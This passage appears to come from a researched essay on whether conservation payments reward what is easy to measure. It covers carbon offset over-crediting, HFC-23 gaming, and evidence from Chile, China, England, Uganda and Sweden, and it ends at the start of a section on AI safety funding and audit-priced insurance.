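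Checking would require local research. Muradian and colleagues cite a study of two river basins in Tanzania where planners were considering payments. Little was known about how the ecosystems affected water flow, and officials had little capacity to monitor the streams or how much water people took from them. They also cite the economist Richard Norgaard, who argues that findings from one ecosystem cannot safely be applied to another of the same kind, because soil, climate and human use differ. A study good enough to justify the payment could therefore cost more than a small scheme can afford. If a scheme pays without such a study, its spending is not evidence that anyone has measured the service.

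### How a wetland becomes a credit

Some services have no natural unit, so someone has to invent one before selling them. In Sabah, Malaysia, the Malua BioBank sells certificates for a 34,000-hectare forest with one of the world's densest populations of orangutans. Each certificate represents 100 square metres of forest, restored and protected for at least 50 years. A company that wants to help orangutans can buy a definite quantity, but it is measured in land rather than orangutans.

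The United States has used the same method on a much larger scale. Under the Clean Water Act, a developer who wants to fill a wetland needs a permit, which may require the developer to make up for the loss elsewhere. A landowner restores or creates a wetland and registers it as a mitigation bank. A government agency certifies the work and issues credits, which the landowner sells to developers. The credits usually represent acres of wetland or lengths of stream, often adjusted for quality. For instance, if assessors judged a restored 20-acre marsh to be half as good as a natural one, they might allow it 10 credits.

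No two wetlands are identical, so they can be traded only if the unit leaves out some of their differences. Suppose a developer fills 10 acres of marsh that held back floodwater above a village, and buys 10 credits from a wetland bank in another valley. The acreage balances, but the village has lost the marsh's flood protection. A more thorough unit would include flood storage, water filtering, plant life and the needs of people nearby, but each addition would make assessment more expensive and leave fewer wetlands that count as equivalent.

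Ecologists have to produce the numbers these trades depend on. In *The Nature That Capital Can See* (2006), the geographer Morgan Robertson argued that the wetland market needs stable, unambiguous measures from scientists, but that what ecologists regard as sound knowledge of a wetland does not translate easily into what lawyers and bankers need.

Hahn and colleagues report two evaluations of American wetland offsets. In Massachusetts, 54% of 391 projects did not comply with the wetland regulations. In California, 46% of 250 sites failed to replace important services that the state had specified. Better enforcement could reduce the rule-breaking in Massachusetts. The Californian result is more worrying for anyone who trusts the unit, because it concerns the services themselves. Both evaluations are over 20 years old, and neither shows how today's large banks perform. Hahn and colleagues put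 much of the blame on regulators who concentrated on compensation and neglected the earlier legal steps of avoiding damage where possible and then minimising it.

### The critics of pricing, and a reply

In 2010, Nicolás Kosoy and Esteve Corbera argued that payment schemes hide much about the ecosystem services they trade. According to Muradian and colleagues' summary, they identified three weaknesses: the schemes simplify complex ecosystems, disregard the many ways people value nature, and take too little account of unequal access to its services. For example, a carbon contract doesn't record that a grove may be sacred to one family and a source of firewood to another.

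In 2011, Erik Gómez-Baggethun and Manuel Ruiz-Pérez described how nature could come to be sold. People begin to speak of nature as useful, economists put a monetary value on its uses, governments create property rights over them, and someone sells them. They used the phrase "the tragedy of well-intended valuation" to describe how an economist who values a marsh in order to save it may help to put it on the market.

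Hahn and colleagues reply that these steps need not follow one another. They calculate that subsidy-like payments from governments make up 97% to 99% of PES for biodiversity. Europe's payments to organic farmers, for instance, are sized to cover the income farmers give up. They argue that such a scheme puts a price on the lost wheat and potatoes rather than the extra birds, and that the commodity it creates is a hectare under a certain use.

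Critics have largely accepted the facts behind this reply. In a 2023 chapter written with Martin-Ortega and others, Gómez-Baggethun and Muradian agree that states run the vast majority of PES schemes and that many work as green rural subsidies. They also note the objection that such schemes still reflect market logic, but spending figures can't settle that objection because it is about ideas and language.

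But the figure of 97% to 99% leaves out biodiversity offsets, and Hahn and colleagues say that their scheme for classifying commodification does not apply directly to carbon markets. People actually trade units of nature in offset and carbon markets, so the reply is strongest on the cases that worried the critics least. Kosoy and Corbera were right that payment simplifies ecosystems, but this can happen without a market. Costa Rica's flat-rate subsidy treated every hectare of forest alike, which is cruder than an American wetland credit adjusted for quality.

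### Countable is not the same as well measured

Carbon has the best unit of measurement but does not receive the most money, which contradicts the simplest form of the funding claim. The payment data do show that payers want something they can count easily, usually land. This is weak evidence of bias, because any enforceable contract needs a condition that both sides can check, so payers would choose countable units even if they cared equally about every service.

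Some services probably attract less money because they are hard to measure. The 2018 count included only 16 voluntary biodiversity offset projects, worth $10.5 million in total. But the people who benefit from biodiversity are also scattered around the world, with no equivalent of a water company to bill them, and the figures don't show how much each of these causes matters. Payment records also can't show the value of services that nobody has ever paid for.

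Payers prefer units that are easy to count, which often leads them to measure poorly. Nearly all watershed schemes, for example, pay for land use rather than clearer water. The hectare is less exact than the ton of carbon, but paying to keep a hectare of old forest standing has the advantage of also protecting the beetles and fungi that live there, even if the payer doesn't know how many there are. Someone who pays by the ton has no financial reason to prefer that forest to a plantation that stores the same amount of carbon.

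## How much of the carbon that was paid for was real?

In the projects that researchers have checked, probably less than a fifth of the carbon that was paid for was real. A ton of carbon is easy to define, but the number of tons a project saved depends on its baseline, which nobody can observe.

### How a forest becomes credits

Most of the evidence on forests comes from private REDD+ projects, which try to prevent deforestation and sell credits that each stand for one metric ton of carbon dioxide. Verra, the world's largest certifier of carbon credits, approved the projects that researchers have studied most.

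The calculation starts with a forecast. The developer picks a reference area, measures how fast it has been losing forest, and predicts how much forest the project site would lose without protection. This prediction is the baseline, and it usually stays fixed for ten years. Satellite images later show how much forest the site really lost. The number of credits for sale is then

credits = (baseline loss − observed loss) × carbon per hectare − leakage − buffer

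Leakage is clearing that the project has moved elsewhere instead of preventing. The buffer is a share of the credits that the developer can't sell, because Verra holds them in reserve in case fire or logging later releases the carbon.

Suppose a protected forest loses 200 hectares a year and would have lost 300 without the project, and that clearing a hectare releases 400 tons. The project saves 100 hectares a year, or 40,000 tons. But if the developer's baseline, the forecast loss without the project, is 600 hectares, the project can claim 400 hectares, or 160,000 tons. A baseline twice the true figure produces four times the credits, even if satellites measure the actual forest loss correctly.

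Miscounting the carbon does less damage. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) cites a sample of 12 projects whose developers put the carbon in each hectare 23% to 30% above the values in the scientific literature. That would inflate the credits by the same percentage.

The deductions are usually too small to make up for a bad baseline. Developers of 75 such projects deducted an average of 2.6% for clearing that moved elsewhere and 4.4% for leakage through markets, such as when a sawmill buys its timber from another forest. *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation* (West, Alford-Jones and colleagues, 2025) compares these figures with an average leakage estimate of 39.6% for the forest sector, where estimates range from −10% to 100%.

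In the example, a 7% deduction for leakage and a 15% buffer would leave about 126,000 credits to sell. If leakage actually cancelled 40% of the benefit, only 24,000 tons would be real. The buffer would help after a fire, but *Embracing imperfection* (Cabiyo and Field, 2025) points out that no such reserve covers miscalculated credits.

### A review of almost a billion tons

Probst and colleagues estimated what share of carbon credits represented real reductions, across many kinds of project. They searched almost 65,000 publications and kept 65 studies with a credible comparison, such as similar land or households outside the project. Fourteen of these evaluated 2,346 projects that sold credits, which accounted for 972 million credits, about a fifth of all those issued. The other 51 examined similar work that earned no credits, such as handing out efficient stoves. Those studies helped to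 explain the results but were not used to calculate the percentages.

For each project, the review estimates

share real = *A* × *I* / *C*

where *C* is the number of credits issued and *I* is the cut in emissions below the baseline, after leakage. *A* is additionality, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Project type | Share of credits that were real | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Wind power, China | No significant effect | Developers would probably have built the wind farms anyway |
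| Improved forest management, United States | No significant effect | Owners enrolled forests that they already logged lightly |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | Developers overestimated stove use and fuel savings |
| Destroying SF6, an industrial gas | 16% | Plants produced more of the gas |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% | Baselines forecast too much clearing |
| Destroying HFC-23, an industrial gas | 68% | Plants produced more of the gas |

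Probst and colleagues put the overall real share at less than 16%. (Their totals, 812 million doubtful credits out of 972 million, give a slightly higher 16.5%.) This may be too low, because they counted wind power and forest management as zero, and failing to find a significant effect does not prove there was none. It may also be too high, because most of the underlying studies left out at least one other source of error, such as leakage, and the review did not count carbon that later escaped.

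The wind farms show most clearly that exact measurement was not enough. Grid companies meter electricity, so a wind farm's output is rarely in doubt. But a wind farm earns most of its money from selling electricity, and carbon credits add too little, too unreliably, to decide whether anyone builds it. Researchers who compared 1,494 credited Chinese wind farms with others built without credits found no significant evidence that the credited ones were less financially viable. If *A* is zero, a wind farm that replaces coal power emitting 100,000 tons of carbon dioxide can earn 100,000 credits without any of them being real.

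American forest credits failed in a similar way. Under California's rules, owners could often compare the carbon on their land with the regional average for that type of forest. Owners who had logged lightly for decades were already above the average, so they could earn credits without changing anything or lying. Economists call this adverse selection. *Improving carbon credit markets* (Delacote, L'Horty and colleagues, 2026) explains that credits are most attractive to people whose projects would happen anyway or whose baselines are too generous, so these projects tend to enter the market unless strict rules keep them out.

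Measurement was a serious problem with the stoves. Most crediting methods rely on occasional surveys, in which people may tell the developer what they think it wants to hear. In a randomised trial with 187 Indian households, 40% of those who received an efficient stove kept using their old one too, and wood use did not fall significantly. The method that meters stoves or fuel directly had the lowest risk of over-crediting. Metering would therefore improve cookstove credits, though it would not have improved the wind farm credits.

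### Making waste gas in order to destroy it

HFC-23 has the best result in the table, but some of the plants that earned those credits appear to have made extra waste gas to be paid for destroying it. Although this is an industrial case and not a payment for an ecosystem service, it gives unusually direct evidence that payment changed what sellers produced.

HFC-23 is a by-product of making a refrigerant. It traps thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide, so a plant could earn thousands of credits for each ton it destroyed. According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, destruction cost less than €1 per ton of carbon dioxide equivalent, while the price of a credit peaked above €24 in 2008. At those prices a plant could profit from making the gas and destroying it.

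The Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations scheme under the Kyoto Protocol, let richer countries buy credits from projects in poorer ones. In *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (2011), Lambert Schneider found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 during periods when the rules did not let them claim credits for destroying it.

*Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) examined Russian plants under Joint Implementation, a related scheme. The plants' waste gas increased abruptly just when operators could earn more credits by producing more of it. Output of their main products did not rise to match, according to Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015). Waste SF6 reached up to 85 times the default value used by the United Nations climate panel. The 16% in the table implies that the SF6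 plants produced about six times as much waste gas as they probably would have without credits.

In The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*, Anja Kollmuss said that the researchers could not prove fraud and could only point to the facts. The evidence also comes from very few plants, because only two of the 19 HFC-23 projects under the Clean Development Mechanism had the gaps in crediting that Probst and colleagues needed for their estimate. A later analysis by Resources for the Future, an American research institute, found that some projects received too many credits and others too few, and that these errors may have cancelled out across the scheme.

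Gas that a plant makes and then burns does not warm the planet much. The harm comes when a buyer uses the resulting credit in place of a real cut, as governments could do to meet their targets under the Kyoto Protocol. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) judges that about three-quarters of the credits from Joint Implementation, one of the Protocol's crediting schemes, were unlikely to be additional. It estimates that using them may have left global emissions about 600 million tons higher than if countries had met their targets at home. This estimate supports the claim of harm if the governments would have made the cuts at home without the credits.

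The developer of a forest carbon project can get more credits by forecasting more deforestation, without protecting any more forest.

### The dispute over the forests

In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (2023), West, Sven Wunder (who also defined payments for ecosystem services) and colleagues replaced such forecasts with observations. For each project site, they combined several unprotected areas into a "synthetic control" that had been losing forest at about the same rate before the project began. They then compared forest loss in the two after the project began. A fall in crop prices, for example, should slow clearing in the control as well, so the project would not get credit for the slowdown.

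Eighteen projects had published enough information to check their credits. Mongabay's *REDD+ projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023) reports that developers' forecasts would have allowed them to claim about 89 million credits, of which only 6.1% represented additional reductions. West and colleagues suggested that developers may have extrapolated from years of unusually high deforestation, kept baselines fixed while conditions changed, or inflated baselines on purpose to sell more credits.

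Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, called for the study's retraction or heavy revision. One of them belonged to an advisory group for Verra's carbon standard, but their objections deserve an answer on their merits. They argued that errors in satellite maps make good projects look ineffective. If a map detects the same share of real clearing in the project and the control, and raises false alarms at the same rate in both, then

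measured difference = true difference × (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

According to its makers, the map detects 83% of forest loss in wet tropical forest and wrongly marks 0.2% of intact forest as lost. At those rates, it understates a project's benefit by 17%. In drier parts of Africa, where the figures are 19% and 8%, it understates the benefit by 89%. Critics also objected to the choice of comparison sites. One rainforest project in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was meant to stop logging in a concession, but three of its four comparison sites were mostly savanna, and none was in a logging concession.

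They also found mistakes in the arithmetic. For example, West and colleagues had compared real reductions with the number of credits developers expected instead of the smaller number issued. Correcting the mistakes raises the real share from 6.1% to 9.8%, which still leaves nine credits in ten without support. The objections to the maps and controls are more serious because they could change the result for any project.

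Newer evaluations with different samples and controls still find heavy over-crediting. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting*, studied 52 projects and estimated that 13.2% of tradable credits were justified. Only 19% of projects met their reported targets. In Colombia, most projects claimed a deforestation risk more than ten times the researchers' estimate, according to iDiv, the German biodiversity research centre where one of the researchers works.

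Estimates for individual projects are less reliable than these totals. Probst and colleagues compared two sets of evaluations of the same 26 projects. The real share was 10.5% in one set and 18.5% in the other, and the correlation between their estimates for individual projects was only 0.4. A buyer can be fairly sure that the market as a whole issued too many credits without knowing which credits to avoid.

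### Bad credits from good projects

*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the University of Cambridge, is the most complete assessment so far. It combined six evaluations of 44 forest projects and found that the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5).

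Yet 36 of the 44 projects lost less forest than their controls. The reduction was statistically significant in only 12 of them, which is why earlier researchers could say that most projects had no significant effect. But if the projects had done nothing, about half should have lost more forest than their controls by chance, and only eight did. Many probably did protect forest, though much less than they claimed.

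The nine projects that issued the most credits account for most of the excess, and without them the ratio falls to about 4. Three projects, two in Madagascar and one in Peru, saved more forest than they claimed. If errors were random, under-crediting should be about as common as over-crediting. Its rarity suggests that errors favour the seller, through adverse selection, deliberate choice or both.

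Swinfield and colleagues also looked for the cause, using 17 projects with mapped reference areas. The reference areas tended to be easier to reach and to have less forest than the projects. At one Peruvian project, people needed an average of 25.5 hours to reach the nearest healthcare, a proxy for access to markets, compared with 13.8 hours in its reference area. Loggers and farmers would probably have cleared the reference area first, even if nobody had protected the project.

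The choice of reference area explained about 57% of the excess credits, and the forecasting models about 78%. These total more than 100% because the developers' own satellite maps reduced the excess by 37%, apparently by detecting less clearing in the reference areas. Measurement of the forest inside the projects contributed only 2%. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 17 projects, but like the wind farm results, they suggest that the baseline was the weak point.

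Developers could also choose among several approved methods, and the one they used often gave a much higher figure than another would have. Both developers and their certifiers stood to gain from issuing more credits.

The study only partly addresses the complaint about satellite maps. Inside the projects, an independent European map showed more clearing than the developers' maps, with a median of 0.26% a year compared with 0.17%. But Mitchard and colleagues had criticised a different map, and project documents rarely give the figures needed to repeat this comparison in reference areas. The six evaluations also share some researchers, including Thales West, who also co-wrote the Cambridge-led study.

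A realistic baseline does not guarantee that a project will protect its forest either. Of 12 project baselines in the Brazilian Amazon, only the Suruí project's, which drew on indigenous knowledge, followed a trend consistent with independent controls. Illegal miners and cattle ranchers overran the project anyway (West et al., 2025).

Over-crediting left the climate worse off only if buyers emitted more because they had credits. If a company buys eleven credits that represent one real ton, and emits eleven tons that it would otherwise have avoided, emissions rise by ten tons. The forest evaluations measure trees, not companies' decisions, so they provide much stronger evidence of over-crediting than of harm.

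### Taking the baseline away from the seller

Verra's replacement method, *VM0048 Reducing Emissions from Deforestation and Forest Degradation* (2023), changes who sets the baseline. Independent data providers measure past deforestation across a jurisdiction, such as a state, and map where the risk is highest. Each project then gets a share of the expected clearing according to its risk, so a remote forest should no longer qualify for the same baseline as one beside a road.

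The change has been slow. Verra completed the first risk maps, for two Brazilian states, in June 2025, according to Carbon Pulse's *Verra operationalises flagship REDD+ methodology in first two jurisdictions* (2025). In November 2025, the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, which awards a quality label to crediting methods, approved VM0048 with conditions in its *Decision on the approval of a carbon-credit Category* (2025). No credits had yet been issued under VM0048 when the rating firm Calyx Global published *VM0048 after two years*.

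Swinfield and colleagues welcome independent baselines but warn that they are still forecasts. In jurisdictions without projects, actual deforestation has differed from such forecasts by as much as 100%. If governments join when they expect deforestation to fall anyway, over-crediting will return on a larger scale.

They would therefore issue credits only after comparing each project with similar unprotected forest over the same period. Some newer methods for replanting and forest management already do something like this. Someone could still make a project look better by deliberately degrading the comparison forest, as West and colleagues noted in 2023. The approach would also mean far fewer credits, at higher prices.

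Buyers may not pay those prices. The market has shrunk to about a quarter of its 2022 peak of $2 billion, according to the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests*. Credits from methods with the Integrity Council's label sell for more. But Delacote and colleagues report that individual projects with better ratings often earn no premium, and that the lowest-quality credits can cost more than the best.

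## When did conservation payments harm what they did not measure, and when did they work?

Conservation payments have sometimes damaged what they did not measure, but researchers have seldom been able to show how much damage they caused. An exception is Chile, where planting subsidies caused about 5% of the native forest loss while they were in force. Payments worked in Uganda, where a randomised trial found that they roughly halved tree loss.

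### Chile's plantations and its native forest

From 1974 to 2012, Chile paid landowners 75% of the cost of planting trees under Decree Law 701. The government wanted to reduce erosion on poor farmland and build up a timber industry. The law excluded land that was originally forested, but officials did little to enforce this. Some owners turned native forest into farmland for a while and then claimed the subsidy for planting trees on it.

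Between 1986 and 2011, plantation area in central and southern Chile doubled, and native forest shrank by about 13%. To find out how much of this the subsidy caused, researchers mapped land use at more than 100,000 points and estimated how strongly the profit from each use influenced landowners' choices. They then simulated the same 25 years with the subsidy, without it, and with a subsidy that nobody could claim for clearing native forest.

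| Simulated change, 1986 to 2011 | With the subsidy | Without it | With native forest excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plantations (hectares) | +1,266,000 | +1,225,000 | +1,254,000 |
| Native forest (hectares) | −260,000 | −248,000 | −249,000 |
| Carbon in plants above ground (tons) | +9.40 million | +9.44 million | +10.02 million |

The subsidy added about 42,000 hectares of plantation and removed about 12,000 hectares of native forest. It did not increase the carbon stored, because native forest usually holds more per hectare than plantations do. In the rainforests of the Los Ríos region, for example, a hectare holds 146 tons of carbon above ground, compared with 37 tons in nearby plantations. The estimated change in stored carbon, a loss of 46,000 tons, is too small to distinguish from zero. Native forest also has more plant species, so the subsidy probably reduced biodiversity slightly.

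Most of the money had no effect on land use. The government paid $408 million towards 912,000 hectares of plantation, an average of $447 a hectare, but owners would have planted nearly all of it anyway. The payments added 42,000 hectares, at almost $10,000 each.

These estimates depend on a model that assumes landowners respond to the subsidy as they would to any equal rise in timber profits, because the researchers didn't know which plots had received it. The published margins of error are also too narrow. They describe the average of 1,000 simulations, so running more simulations would shrink them. But farm-level evidence points the same way. *Are forest plantation subsidies affecting land use change and off-farm income?* (2020), a study of small Chilean landowners, found that subsidised plantations replaced mainly pasture, and to a lesser extent crops and native forest.

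The last column of the table suggests that Chile could have avoided most of the harm without measuring biodiversity. If officials had enforced the ban on clearing native forest, the subsidy would still have added 29,000 hectares of plantation, but it would have reduced native forest by less than 2,000 hectares. It would also have increased carbon storage by 573,000 tons.

### Birds and bees on China's slopes

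China's Grain for Green programme pays rural households to replace crops on slopes with trees, shrubs or grass. It began in 1999, mainly to control soil erosion. By 2013 the government had spent $46.9 billion and reported 27.8 million hectares of new forest. Most of this forest is meant to produce timber, fruit or other cash crops, and wildlife was a secondary consideration.

Hua, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Opportunities for biodiversity gains under the world's largest reforestation programme*, collected published records of what households had planted. They found single-species plantations at 166 of 202 locations, and native forest at only three. They then surveyed birds and bees in part of Sichuan Province, comparing the new forests with cropland and with the remaining native forest.

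Planted forests with two to five tree species had about as many bird species as cropland during the breeding season and 25% to 41% more outside it. Single-species plantations had about as many bird species as cropland, or fewer. Eucalyptus plantations had about as many bee species as cropland, but the other planted forests had 87% to 92% fewer, probably because few flowers grow under the trees.

Households apparently didn't have to give up income to plant a better forest for birds, so the multitask problem doesn't seem to explain this. Hua and colleagues interviewed 166 households and found that mixed forests earned about as much as single-species ones and took about as much work, although only 54 of the interviews gave usable profit figures. The government could probably have had more birds at no extra cost to households, but it had not made birds a condition of payment. Native forest, however,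 would have cost households up to $431 a hectare each year in lost income.

The survey compared types of land at one moment, which is weaker evidence than following the same slopes before and after planting. The programme had left so little cropland on slopes that Hua and colleagues had to survey flatter fields, which may support more or fewer species than sloping ones. Their traps caught only 546 bees. Cropland may also be the wrong baseline, because rural families increasingly lived on city wages and might have abandoned some steep fields without being paid to. Bees did much worse on the planted land than on farmland, but nobody knows how they would have done without the programme.

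Researchers, too, have paid little attention to wildlife. Wang and colleagues (2019) noted that a very large review of China's land programmes, published the year before, could cite only one study of how the reforestation affected biodiversity, the one discussed above. Many studies had examined soil and water.

### England's biodiversity units

England has tried to measure biodiversity directly. Since February 2024, or April 2024 for small sites, developers who are not exempt have had to produce 10% more "biodiversity units" than their land had before they built on it. They can create habitat on the site or buy units from landowners who create it elsewhere. This is a legal duty with a market attached, so it's closer to the American wetland rules than to a subsidy. The units come from a formula:

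units = area × distinctiveness × condition × strategic significance

Distinctiveness ranges from 2 for common habitats to 8 for the rarest and most important, and condition ranges from 1 to 3. Strategic significance adds as much as 15% for habitats that serve a local plan for nature.

Suppose a developer buys 10 hectares of common grassland in poor condition. It is worth 10 × 2 × 1 = 20 units, so the developer must provide 22, a 10% gain. Without the official formula's discounts on future habitat for risk and delay, the developer could meet that target with 2.75 hectares of more distinctive grassland in moderate condition (2.75 × 4 × 2 = 22). The developer could then build on the other 7.25 hectares, and the site would still show a gain.

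*Exploring the ecological outcomes of mandatory biodiversity net gain* (zu Ermgassen, Marsh and colleagues, 2021) shows this pattern in real plans from six councils that had adopted similar rules early. The plans covered about 1,000 hectares of development and promised 20.5% more biodiversity units, but would leave 34% less open habitat. Developers were to provide 95% of the units on land they managed themselves. English councils rarely inspect such land unless someone complains, and the slowest habitats take 32 years to reach the promised condition.

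The 34% does not measure the effect of the rules. Much of the loss came from building on farmland, and people would probably have built many of the same houses without any duty to replace habitat. Researchers would need to compare these developments with similar ones outside the rules to estimate the effect, and visit the finished sites, because the plans record only what developers promised.

More units do not reliably mean more animals. *England's statutory biodiversity metric enhances plant, but not bird nor butterfly, biodiversity* (Marshall, Wade and colleagues, 2024) reports that, across 24 sites, each extra unit was associated with about 1% more plant species, but it found no relationship between units and birds or butterflies. *A globally influential area-condition metric is a poor proxy for invertebrate biodiversity* (Duffus, Atkins and colleagues, 2025) reports on beetles, spiders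 and other ground invertebrates trapped on 36 plots of grassland and farmland. Neither the number of animals nor the number of species was reliably related to the score.

Both samples were small. Marshall and colleagues had bird records from only eight sites, so they could have missed a modest relationship with the score. In one of the four sets of invertebrate counts, a relationship narrowly missed statistical significance. The wildlife data in both studies date from before the rule became compulsory. If the units were already a poor guide to animals then, we can explain the problem without the drift claim, which holds that payment weakens the link between a measure and its target.

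The score also depends on who does the scoring. If an ecologist classifies a field as "other neutral grassland" instead of "modified grassland", its units double, and so does what the developer owes for building on it. When zu Ermgassen and colleagues gave seven grassland specialists the survey information for 13 patches, the specialists agreed with the original habitat type and condition only 31% of the time. Seven people are too few for firm statistics, but Carbon Pulse's *Ecologists’ habitat condition judgements really matter for UK biodiversity net gain* (2026) reports a newer study that also found professional judgement can greatly affect developers' obligations. The developer usually pays the ecologist, and could press for a favourable classification where ecologists might honestly disagree.

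Evidence since the rule became compulsory mostly concerns how widely it applies. According to The Construction Index's *75% of planning applications claim exemptions from BNG rules* (2025), developers claimed exemption in more than three-quarters of applications in the first year, excluding those from householders. The percentage doesn't show how many claims were justified. Defra, the environment ministry, had already responded to concerns about exemptions in *Reflections on biodiversity net gain 9 months after going live* (2024), saying that the system seemed to be working as intended because projects with little effect on habitat, such as building on tarmac, are supposed to be exempt. The Independent reported that just over 700 hectares were set aside for new habitat in the first year, while Natural England, the government's nature agency, had suggested between 1,551 and 17,060 hectares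 a year.

Defra's *Biodiversity Net Gain* (2026) projects that England's biodiversity net gain rule will prevent the loss of 6,000 to 10,000 hectares of habitat a year. The official evaluation, Natural England's *Biodiversity Net Gain (BNG) Evaluation Report* (2026), could not confirm this because builders had completed few developments under the rule. It relied instead on a survey, focus groups and interviews, in which most participants were optimistic. The Royal Society's *Ecological implications of nature offset markets in England* (2025) warned that replacement habitats could be smaller, less diverse and in worse condition than those destroyed, and called for a review of whether this was happening. Harm is therefore a serious possibility in England, but nobody has demonstrated it yet.

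A recent change may make it easier to find out. Since 6 August 2026, new applications for sites of up to 0.2 hectares have been exempt. Researchers could compare sites just below this limit with sites just above it, but the comparison would fail if developers drew their boundaries to stay under the limit.

### A randomised trial in Uganda

*Cash for carbon* (Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues, 2017) tested payments in western Uganda against a randomly chosen comparison group, which the studies in Chile, China and England lacked. Public lotteries selected 60 of 121 villages, where a local conservation charity offered forest owners 70,000 shillings (about $28) a year for each hectare they left standing. The programme ran for two years from 2011. Owners had to enrol all their natural forest, so they couldn't collect the payment for one patch while clearing another.

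Satellite images taken about 18 months into the programme, sharp enough to distinguish individual trees, showed that tree cover had fallen by 4.2% in the villages with payments and by 9.1% in the others. The images were an independent check because payments depended on inspections on the ground, not on the images.

Only 32% of owners in the chosen villages enrolled, largely because many others had not heard of the programme or did not understand it. Those who joined seem to have been at least as likely as their neighbours to clear trees. Jayachandran and colleagues calculated that if the 32% had instead been the owners least likely to clear trees, the payments would have saved no forest, even if everyone had kept to the contract. This kind of adverse selection ruined many American forest credits.

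The trial also addressed much of the leakage problem. The satellite images covered whole villages, so any clearing that owners moved to a neighbour's land would have counted against the programme. The researchers found no sign that clearing had moved to nearby government reserves or to the comparison villages. They could not rule out extra clearing farther away, for instance if timber dealers bought their wood in another district instead.

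The programme's value for money depends on what owners did after the payments stopped, and the researchers had no data on that. They estimated that it cost $0.46 to delay the emission of each ton of carbon dioxide. The benefit would be 0.8 times the cost if owners caught up on the delayed clearing at once, 2.4 times if they cleared faster than usual for four years until they had caught up, and 14.8 times if they went back to their normal pace.

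Even the best-tested success may have done harm that its main measure, the tree count, did not capture. Owners in the programme patrolled their land more and let fewer people gather firewood there. Landowners in the area often allow poorer neighbours to collect wood, so the programme may well have left some people who owned no forest worse off.

### Payment per wolverine litter

Sweden's payments to reindeer herders use the measure closest to the program's goal. The government wants more wolverines, which are rare and kill reindeer, and has paid for each confirmed litter since 1996. The payment does not depend on how many reindeer the wolverines kill, so a village that guards its herd well keeps its reindeer and still gets paid. Killing a breeding female would probably reduce the village's payment the next year.

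*Paying for an Endangered Predator Leads to Population Recovery* (Persson, Rauset and Chapron, 2015) reported that confirmed litters more than doubled in about a decade. Because the scheme covered herding villages generally, there was no comparison group like Uganda's, and other protection for wolverines may have contributed. Litters are also an imperfect measure, since cubs can die before they breed and the payment gives herders little reason to spare adult males. But it would be hard for a village to produce many more litters without helping the wolverine population, whereas tree planting can easily increase without helping a forest.

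### Average effects and people's own motives

On average, payments have reduced deforestation much less than they did in Uganda. A 2014 review by Cyrus Samii and colleagues estimated that payments in low- and middle-income countries reduced annual deforestation by 0.21 percentage points. In a region with 10,000 hectares of forest, that would save 21 hectares a year. In Uganda the difference was about 3 percentage points a year, although the satellite data there also included single trees cut inside the forest, which most studies miss. A 2019 review by Birte Snilsveit and colleagues found that payments may reduce deforestation and raise household incomes, but that most of the evidence was of low quality.

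The average effect is probably small partly because schemes often pay to protect forest that would have survived anyway (low additionality). Private forest in western Uganda was disappearing quickly, but in places like Costa Rica or the Mexican communities, so little was being cleared that even a perfectly run scheme could save little.

Payment could also weaken people's existing reasons for conserving, which economists call motivation crowding. A farmer who has protected a spring out of duty may come to see the work as a paid job and stop when the payments end. Payment can also strengthen those reasons if the farmer takes it as a sign that other people value the work. In a 2015 review of 18 studies, Julian Rode, Erik Gómez-Baggethun and Torsten Krause found evidence of both effects, so it isn't safe to assume either one.

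The danger should be greatest where people have strong motives of their own, as in the Mexican communities, because payment adds little and has more to displace. Any harm would show up mainly after a scheme ends. The Ugandan satellite images were taken while owners still expected to be paid, so they can't show whether the programme changed how owners felt about their forest.

### What the successes had in common

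In Uganda and Sweden, the measures were hard to satisfy without doing some good. An owner who leaves a forest standing keeps its carbon in place, and a village with more wolverine litters very probably has more wolverines. Chile, by contrast, counted a hectare of pine plantation as a success even if it replaced native forest that held several times as much carbon. England's units are more elaborate, but nobody has shown that increasing them brings back birds or insects.

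Leaving a benefit unpaid also did less harm where the same land provided both it and the paid benefit. The Ugandan payments preserved existing forest, which should also protect the chimpanzees living there, although nobody counted them. In Chile, plantations and native forest competed for the same land, so paying for plantations put pressure on native forest. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model describes this as the difference between complements and substitutes, and a payer can often see in advance which case applies. China's case is less discouraging than Chile's, because mixed forest would have suited both the households and the birds.

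Without a good comparison group, it is easy to misjudge both the benefit and the harm a payment caused, though having one does not make the payment work. Someone who looked only at Chile's totals would greatly overestimate both how much plantation the subsidy added and how much native forest it destroyed. Sweden's success is less certain than Uganda's because it lacks a good comparison group, even though its measure is better.

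## Does money for AI safety go to what is easiest to measure?

In 2024, Open Philanthropy, a large American funder of AI safety research, put about two-thirds of its technical grants into tests. Larger sums have since gone to research that doesn't produce a score. Only a handful of insurers base their terms on a score.

Money can reward good scores on AI tests, or it can fund the writing of the tests. An insurer that charges a developer less for a good score rewards the developer for raising it, as the school in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model rewards the teacher for raising students' test scores. A foundation that pays researchers to write a test doesn't reward anyone for the result, because the researchers keep their grant even if every model fails. Such grants may draw researchers away from other work, but they give developers no reason to rehearse for the test.

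### Insurance priced by audit

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, comes closest to paying for a safety score. It writes a standard for AI agents, tests agents against it and offers liability cover for agent failures. According to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025), the cost and availability of the cover depend directly on the audit results, and safer systems get better terms.

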